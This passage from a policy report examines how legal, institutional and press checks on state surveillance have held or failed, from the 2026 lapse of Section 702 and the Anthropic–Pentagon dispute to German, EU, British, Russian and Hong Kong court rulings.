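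The number of uncounted searches could easily be larger than the reported number. If each of the FBI's 10,600 targets had written to five Americans and staff had filtered once for each American, that would be 53,000 searches, about seven times the official count for 2025. The official count can also be too high, because if one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. So the large fall in 2022 and 2023 is probably real, but nobody outside the government can tell how much of the 2024 fall was real.

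The total also doesn't show whom the FBI searched for. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. A few searches of this kind could do more to protect those in power than many searches for hackers' victims.

### The January 2025 ruling

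In January 2025 a federal court in New York released the country's first decision that searches for Americans in Section 702 data ordinarily require a warrant. The case concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom agents had arrested in 2011 for trying to join a militant group in Pakistan. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. The case was on appeal in early 2026.

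Hasbajrami could challenge the searches only because the government told him about them in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. The Justice Department began telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702 only after the Snowden revelations. Few people get such a notice. ODNI reports that the government gave notice of plans to use certain FISA evidence in two criminal proceedings in 2024 and six in 2025.

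### Congress lets the law lapse

Section 702 had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 but not in 2026. After a short extension in the spring, a procedural vote failed in the Senate in early June when seven Republicans joined Democrats, as reported in CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

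One reason members had become less willing to trust the agencies was the surveillance court's secret opinion of 17 March 2026, in which the court renewed the programme for a year but objected to the filtering tools. The public learned of the opinion only because *The New York Times* reported it three weeks later (The American Prospect, 2026). The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, and the administration refused. RISAA sets a 180-day deadline for deciding whether important opinions can be made public. The court's March 2025 opinion came out after 178 days, but the 2026 one was still secret in early December.

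The second was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Wyden's letter described Pulte as known for bogus investigations of Democrats, and urged senators not to renew the law without a warrant requirement. So the dispute was partly about who would hold the power, and a more trusted president might have avoided that part of it.

The lapse has not yet stopped any collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. By the Brennan Center's calculation, they run until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target whose messages it wanted to collect this way. Each of the surveillance court's 11 judges would have to decide about 87 applications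 a day to cover all of the 2025 targets, so in practice the agencies would have to drop most of those targets.

That may never happen. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by anoni.net on 4 December, reports that this was still unsettled as of 18 November. It also reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. In June, two senior Republican senators had suggested that the president could authorise surveillance by executive order if necessary.

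Civil liberties groups want Congress to require the government to get a warrant before searching surveillance data for information about an American. This requirement would not protect foreigners whose messages pass through American companies.

### Why courts turn away claims of a chill

An American court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning that the defendant caused them a concrete injury the court could remedy. People who have merely become more careful usually fail this test.

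In the late 1960s, US Army agents watched protests and kept files on civilians who had nothing to do with the military. Christopher Pyle, a former intelligence officer, exposed this in a magazine in January 1970. Activists sued, saying that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the leading case on such claims, the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four because they hadn't shown any specific present or future harm beyond their own reluctance to speak. By then the Army had cut back the programme under pressure from the press and Congress.

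*Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the 2013 challenge to NSA surveillance, made it harder to sue over surveillance. The plaintiffs argued that Section 702 probably exposed their calls with people abroad, and that they had paid for flights to speak to those people in person. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting the messages, and capture a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

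A chain of events can be uncertain even when each step is likely. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, all five happen about a third of the time. But a lawyer with ten contacts, each involving the same five steps, would have a 98 per cent chance that the agency collected a conversation with at least one of them, if the chains were independent. They aren't fully independent, since the surveillance court approves one set of rules for all targets. Even so, a test applied to one chain at a time can miss a harm that is nearly certain for somebody with many contacts.

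Studies since 2013 haven't changed these rulings because, as the Deseret News article notes, they can't show that surveillance injured a particular plaintiff. The findings are also uncertain, which gives judges another reason for caution, although the article treats the chilling effect as proved. The government told the oversight board that it hadn't assessed whether Section 702 discourages speech because it had "no reliable way to do so".

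The Wikimedia Foundation, which publishes Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over the copying of internet traffic. An appeals court let the suit continue in 2017 because Wikimedia had so much traffic that the NSA had almost certainly copied some of it. The court did not rely on a loss of readers, although a publisher can count the readers it loses. In 2021 the same court ended the case because defending it would have revealed state secrets.

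Plaintiffs have done better when they could prove what the government had done, and that proof has mattered more than better measurements of how people reacted. The groups that won the 2015 phone records case could sue because they were Verizon customers and the leaked order covered every Verizon customer. The foreign academics' case against the Trump administration also succeeded, after a trial about the arrests of particular people.

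### An oversight board that can't act

The board that reviewed the phone records has been unable to operate normally since January 2025. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and gave its members access to classified programmes. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended that a court review searches for Americans in Section 702 data.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, the White House asked members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and Trump fired them and a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum.

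LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law gives members six-year terms but doesn't expressly forbid the president to fire them (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone record searches in 2009, ruled the firings illegal. If the president could fire members at will, Walton wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In November 2026 the board's independence was still before the appeals court, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect it.

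The board still released a report in September 2025, which ODNI cites. It found that the agencies had updated their privacy policies to comply with a 2022 presidential order. But a board without a quorum can't start major investigations, and its critical findings used to come from the members who are now gone. Congress therefore debated Section 702 in 2026 without a working board. The board also lacked a quorum before the January 2018 renewal.

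### Data that agencies can buy

Most of these rules apply when an agency demands or intercepts data, but they apply much less when it buys the data. Phone apps collect people's location data and sell it to data brokers, who combine and resell it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security began buying such data in 2017.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it does. A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records directly to the government without legal process, but it doesn't stop them from selling many kinds of records to a broker who then sells them to an agency.

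The Privacy Act of 1974, also from the Church Committee period, bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include law enforcement. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the act needs broader coverage and an independent body to enforce it. Agencies now largely decide for themselves what they may do with purchased data. A 2024 ODNI framework requires extra safeguards for sensitive purchases, but a later director could withdraw it.

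In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Wyden and colleagues included a similar ban in their 2026 proposal. Montana passed such a law in 2025, but it binds only the state's own agencies.

AI makes this gap more important because agencies can now search far more of the data they buy. The gap also means that a promise to use AI only for "lawful" monitoring would still allow a great deal of it.

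### When a company refuses

Surveillance programmes often depend on private companies, which can sometimes refuse. In 2001 the phone company Qwest declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, according to *USA Today*. The programme continued with other companies' records. Yahoo went to the surveillance court in 2007 to fight orders under the law that preceded Section 702. It lost, and began to comply after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day.

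Some companies go further than refusing to hand over user data and keep almost none. When the messaging service Signal received a subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the account's creation date and the date of its last connection, anoni.net reports. The case did not involve FISA, but the same limit would apply to a FISA order.

Anthropic tried to set limits through a contract. It had signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows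 Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) quotes both men's posts.

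The courts disagreed partly because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that one designation rests on a military procurement law and the other on a general one, and that it had to challenge them in separate courts. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the military designation in March. In August, the judge ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

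The appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

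On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). Both decisions can be in force at once, so Anthropic remains under one designation despite having won on the other.

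Anthropic kept its models out of uses it objected to, at least under that contract, but it is too early to say whether the refusal prevented any surveillance. The Pentagon can buy models from companies that set fewer conditions, as the NSA could collect phone records without Qwest. A refusal works best when the product is hard to replace or several suppliers refuse together.

The label also makes refusing riskier for everyone else. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports Anthropic's argument that the case matters to every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. The trade association CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and adding to contractors' uncertainty (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). A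 company deciding whether to ask for limits is much like Schauer's speaker, who keeps quiet because speaking can bring losses even to someone in the right. The Pentagon's supporters could answer that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools, though that argument is stronger when Congress has written rules for those uses.

### Before and after a leak

Most of the checks that worked before any leak came from inside the government. Justice Department lawyers refused to approve a surveillance programme in 2004, the surveillance court restricted phone record searches in 2009, and auditors found the FBI's filtering tool in 2024. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new use of Section 702 against drug trafficking, then approved it seven weeks later after the agencies tightened their rules. In each case insiders corrected how an agency worked, but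 the programme continued or soon returned in another form.

COINTELPRO and the bulk collection of phone records ended only after someone took secret files to the press. The Church Committee, the 1978 law and Congress's debate on the 2001 wiretaps also followed press disclosures. Total Information Awareness is the exception, because the Pentagon had announced it and Congress didn't need a leak. Section 702 lapsed in 2026. Its expiry date would have forced a vote without any disclosure, but press reports about the secret opinion gave members a reason to vote no.

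These cases probably make the checks look better than they are, since a programme that never leaked can't appear in the table. Much has also depended on individuals. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, a former captain exposed the Army's files, and a contractor exposed the phone records.

Expiry dates and published counts depend less on such people. Section 215 and Section 702 both expired because Congress did not vote to renew them. But Congress had already renewed both several times, and the FBI's filtering tools made the published counts unreliable. If Congress restores Section 702, letting an auditor inspect the software directly, rather than rely on the FBI to record its own searches, would make the next counts much easier to believe.

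## Which checks on surveillance held outside the United States

American courts usually turn away people who can't prove that the government watched them. Several European courts will hear a challenge from anyone a surveillance law could affect, so they have ruled on many more programmes. Those rulings have seldom ended a programme. More often, the legislature has passed a new law that permits most of the same monitoring under stricter rules.

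### The German census

In 1983 West Germany planned a census that would ask people about their jobs, homes and journeys to work, with a fine for anyone who refused to answer. Officials could use the answers to correct local population registers, and could pass individual records, without names, to other authorities.

Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court before anyone had to fill in a census form. The court normally waits until officials have applied a law to someone, but it made an exception because the census would soon have reached everybody and people could not take back their answers.

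The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a meeting may stay away, and that this chilling effect harms democracy as well as the person. The judges derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle who may use their data.

The court upheld the questions but struck down the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers. It also required stronger safeguards for the answers. Parliament passed a new law in 1985 without the register comparison, and the census went ahead in 1987 despite calls for a boycott.

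The German judges cited no evidence that anyone would stay away from a meeting. The US Supreme Court had dismissed much the same argument in 1972 as a "subjective" chill. But the German court also had a practical reason to take distrust seriously, because people who distrust a census may lie on the form.

### Germany's foreign intelligence service

Germany's Federal Intelligence Service (BND) takes foreigners' messages from telecommunications networks and uses search terms to pick out the ones of interest. No statute covered this until 2016, when Parliament passed a law authorising it. Journalists who reported on human rights abuses abroad challenged that law.

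The complainants couldn't show that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had intercepted their communications, and the country's administrative courts had rejected earlier cases for that reason. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, the Constitutional Court heard their complaint anyway, because people who have no way of learning about secret surveillance could otherwise never challenge it.

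Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German basic rights protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance. According to its press release, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), a valid law would have to limit how much data the Federal Intelligence Service collects and from where, and give journalists and lawyers extra protection. It would also have to create two kinds of independent oversight: a court-like body with the final say on important steps, and inspectors who could make random checks on their own initiative.

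But the court accepted that the BND could collect messages without suspecting anyone, and left the old law in force until the end of 2021. *German Federal Constitutional Court demands more oversight on BND spying* (erdgeist, 2020), on the website of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, summed up the result as more oversight but continued mass surveillance.

In 2021 the German parliament passed a law that created an Independent Control Council, whose judges review important steps in advance. The law also capped the BND's collection at 30 per cent of existing telecommunications networks, which is a loose limit. The council was the larger change, because its review doesn't depend on a journalist finding out about a programme and suing.

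### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

The closest precedent for AI monitoring is a 2023 ruling on software that links police databases and looks for connections between people. Police in Hesse used such a system, built on the American company Palantir's Gotham software, thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a similar law but hadn't used it. The court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), says that police could compile comprehensive profiles "with just one click", including profiles of people they didn't suspect of anything.

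The court ruled that the more far-reaching the analysis a law allows, the stronger the reason police must have for using it, but it didn't ban the software or AI.

| What the law lets police do | When they may do it |
|---|---|
| Use almost any data and method, including self-learning systems | When there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty |
| Use restricted data or methods | When there is an identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or a less definite danger to something as important as life |
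| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | When the use fits the rules on the purposes for which police collected the data |

The states argued that their software couldn't yet do everything the laws permitted. The judges replied that they had to assess what the laws allowed, regardless of what the technology could do at the time. This matters for AI because a law that permits "data analysis" without further limits also covers more powerful tools that the police buy years later.

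The bottom row of the table may be too generous. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that efficient software can remove bureaucratic friction that acts as a check on the police. If an officer needed two days to link one person's records by hand, a hundred officers could profile about 11,000 people in a working year of 220 days. Software that took a minute per person could profile as many in about eight days. The profiles would contain the same information, but the police would no longer have to choose whom to investigate.

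### What the German states did next

The court struck down Hamburg's rule at once and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. Until then, Hessian police had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from wiretaps and informers, among other sources.

Hesse passed a new law in time. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which had brought the original cases, challenged that law in June 2024 and argues that it leaves essential rules to the police. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, Bavaria's police used a Gotham-based system for at least a year without any legal basis. GFF also challenged Bavaria's law in 2025. North Rhine-Westphalia made extensive changes to its law while a complaint was pending. The court declined to hear that case in February 2026, and the state's police still use Gotham.

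GFF is a party to these cases, but others have reached similar conclusions. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the limits the court described, especially on which data the software may search. Draft laws would let two federal police forces use the technology. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises the drafts for leaving questions about discrimination and human control unanswered.

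In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law on the Federal Criminal Police. Parliament rewrote the law in 2017, and the court then rejected parts of the new version (JURIST, *Germany court rules parts of federal police surveillance law incompatible with constitution*, 2024). Each round of rulings and revisions takes years, and the police usually keep some version of the power in the meantime. The rulings have clearly changed the laws, but it is harder to tell how much they have reduced police surveillance, because the court mostly reviews the wording of statutes, and a minister can answer to a parliament only if both understand the software. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, warns that they currently know too little about it.

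### Data retention in the European Union

The EU Court of Justice set stricter limits than the German court, but governments found more ways around them. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In April 2014 the court annulled the directive. Like the German judges in 1983, it based its decision partly on surveillance's chilling effect, saying that such storage was likely to make people feel constantly watched.

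Many national laws based on the directive stayed in force. In December 2016 the court ruled that member states couldn't order general retention to fight crime either. The campaign group Privacy International examined 21 member states the following year and found that none fully complied.

In October 2020 the court made an exception for governments facing a serious and genuine threat to national security, which could order general retention for a limited, renewable period. France's highest administrative court decided in April 2021 that France faced such a threat, and the government began renewing its order every year. Denmark passed a law on the same model. An emergency exception can therefore preserve a whole surveillance system if a government may declare the emergency itself and national judges accept the declaration.

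The rulings had some effect in Germany. Its regulator stopped enforcing the national retention law in 2017, and the EU court ruled against that law in 2022. But the court has also moved closer to the governments' position. In April 2024 it allowed general storage of IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) under strict conditions, even to catch people who share copyrighted files. The following year Germany's new coalition agreed to bring back three months of IP address storage.

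### Britain makes its programmes legal

Snowden's files also showed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was copying huge amounts of internet traffic from undersea cables. Human rights groups challenged this in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that takes complaints from anyone who suspects interception, but the tribunal rejected most of their case. The groups then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Big Brother Watch and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had already applied there directly because they saw no effective remedy in Britain.

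Under pressure, the government also admitted in 2015 that its agencies held large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to them, and had been collecting phone records in bulk under a vague law from 1984. The tribunal later ruled that both practices had been unlawful while they were secret.

Parliament responded to the disclosures with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which gave the programmes a firm legal basis. For the most intrusive powers, a minister signs the warrant and an independent senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, has to approve it. The act also expanded monitoring by giving the government a new power to make internet companies keep, for up to a year, records of the services their customers connect to.

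The European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* in May 2021, almost eight years after the first application. It held that bulk interception doesn't violate human rights in itself but needs safeguards from start to finish, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Britain's old system had three defects: no independent body authorised the warrants, applications didn't list the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. The system also failed to protect journalists' confidential material.

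In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the court called the old system's independent commissioner effective and its tribunal a robust remedy, but said they couldn't make up for the lack of independent approval at the start. The ruling had little immediate effect because it concerned a law from 2000 that the 2016 act had already replaced. But Britain later required a judicial commissioner's approval before analysts search bulk data for journalists' confidential material.

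Judicial approval needs inspection to back it up. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. It had been aware of problems for about three years. After an inspection, the commissioner concluded that judges wouldn't have approved some of the warrants if they had known. The judges had relied on assurances that weren't true, and they could not have discovered this from the applications alone.

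A 2024 amendment loosened some rules. Agencies can now use a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a judge approves a category of data, the agency can add datasets that fit it. One aim was to make it easier to train machine learning models. The amendment also widened the use of internet connection records to find unknown suspects. Some companies may have to warn the government before making changes, such as stronger encryption, that would reduce its access.

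### Facial recognition under European law

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities of the protest in advance.

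In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russian police had violated Glukhin's privacy by using facial recognition to identify him, and that using the technology against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect. Glukhin couldn't prove that police had used it, since Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The court accepted that they had, because they identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. It declined to decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general. Cocito (2024) points out that the judgment calls for detailed rules and safeguards, not a ban.

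The EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition, and other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places. There are three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

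A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, defence or the military.

The ban also covers only live use. Police who record a march and run the software the next day face looser rules. They need approval within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect, and the search must have some link to a crime. Under the act, police couldn't have searched for Glukhin live, and his minor offence probably wouldn't have justified a later search either. But a government could get round the limit on later searches by making unauthorised protest a crime.

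Later searches count as high-risk uses of AI, which brings duties such as keeping records and having people check the results. According to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026), police data analysis tools like those in Hesse usually count as high-risk too. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

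The ban is recent, and national authorities are largely responsible for enforcing it. Hungary passed its law on identifying Pride marchers about six weeks after the ban took effect, and no EU body had stopped the law by the day of the march.

### Russia

Russia had most of the formal safeguards. Its law required police to get a judge's approval before tapping a phone, and until 2022 its citizens could appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. Roman Zakharov, a publisher in St Petersburg, sued in 2003 over equipment that let the security services tap any mobile phone. Russian courts dismissed the case. According to Strasbourg Observers (2015), only people who could prove interception had a remedy, and nobody could get proof because the state never told people it had tapped them.

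In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Zakharov didn't need to prove he had been under surveillance, because Russian law exposed every mobile phone user to secret surveillance. Official figures in the case show that Russian judges approved 594,194 of 609,983 requests to intercept communications in 2013, or 97 per cent. They approved 58 per cent more requests that year than in 2009. One district court reported that it had never refused a request.

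Some Russian judges saw no supporting evidence for the surveillance requests they reviewed. The security services could connect directly to the phone networks without showing anyone a warrant, so a judge's refusal would have had little effect on an officer willing to ignore it. These facts are stronger evidence of weak oversight than the judges' high approval rate, since British judicial commissioners also approve nearly everything they see, and agencies that expect scrutiny may not submit weak requests.

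President Vladimir Putin responded to the judgment within two weeks by signing a law that let Russia's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. In 2016 another law required phone and internet companies to store the content of messages for up to six months. Russia was no longer bound by the European Convention on Human Rights from September 2022, so by the time Glukhin won, his government had stopped answering the court's letters. The judgment did not lead Moscow to switch off any of its cameras, which numbered more than 220,000 by 2022.

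### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's checks on surveillance worked at first but later failed. In 2006, two activists persuaded its courts that the government had no proper legal basis for wiretaps. The judges gave the government six months to fix this, and the legislature passed a law that August. The law required a panel of judges to approve interception and created an independent commissioner to review how the agencies used their powers. This was close to the German pattern, although Hong Kong's people had never been able to vote their government out.

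In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Under its implementing rules, police can intercept communications in national security cases with approval from the chief executive, who heads the city's government, instead of from a judge. The chief executive also chooses which judges may hear such cases, and no court can review the decisions of the committee that oversees national security.

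The other checks disappeared soon afterwards. *Apple Daily*, the largest pro-democracy newspaper, closed in June 2021 after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. New election rules that year let only government-approved "patriots" stand for the legislature. The 2006 law still applies to ordinary crime, but the government created a separate route for the cases where it most wanted to avoid a judge.

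### What the checks that held had in common

Four features might explain why some checks worked: courts could hear people who couldn't prove they were watched, a regulator could inspect the agency, the press was free to publish leaks, and governments could lose power to their opponents.

| Place | Standing without proof | Regulator that can inspect | Free press | Alternation in power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
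| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrower laws, but the programmes continued |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Programmes made legal, with judges' approval |
| France, on data retention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General retention continued |
| United States | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some programmes ended |
| Hong Kong before 2020 | Yes | From 2006 | Yes | No | Judges' approval for wiretaps |
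| Hong Kong since 2020 | Not in security cases | Not in security cases | No | No | No judge needed in security cases |
| Russia | Only in Strasbourg | No | No | No | Surveillance grew |

France shows that all four features together don't guarantee much. They aren't all necessary either, since the United States ended the bulk collection of phone records although its courts rarely hear people who can't prove they were watched, and Hong Kong began requiring judges to approve wiretaps although parties there didn't alternate in power. A free press is the only one of the four present in every place where a check had any effect. Independent courts were present in the same places, so they may explain some of the effect that a free press seems to have had.

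Letting people challenge a surveillance law without proving they were watched seems to affect which laws courts examine more than how much monitoring survives. Judges can set limits before a leak reveals the surveillance, as they did for software Hamburg had not used. But a court that finds a surveillance law too broad will usually tell the legislature how to write a better one, and the legislature usually wants to keep the programme.

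A change of government can end a surveillance system altogether, which courts seldom do. Britain's Labour government began issuing identity cards backed by a central register in 2009. The coalition that replaced it in 2010 cancelled the scheme and destroyed the register. A new government also has a reason to expose what its predecessor did. After Poland's ruling party lost the 2023 election, the new justice minister disclosed that the authorities had used the spyware Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. But new governments also keep inherited powers they find useful, and Britain's 2016 act has survived a change of ruling party.

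These conclusions rest on seven table rows from six places, with one city appearing twice. The cases aren't independent, since Germany and France are subject to both European courts, as Britain was until it left the EU. The four features also tend to appear and disappear together. With so few cases, nobody can say how much any one feature would achieve without the others, or whether the features would still work against an agency that needed far fewer people to run its monitoring.
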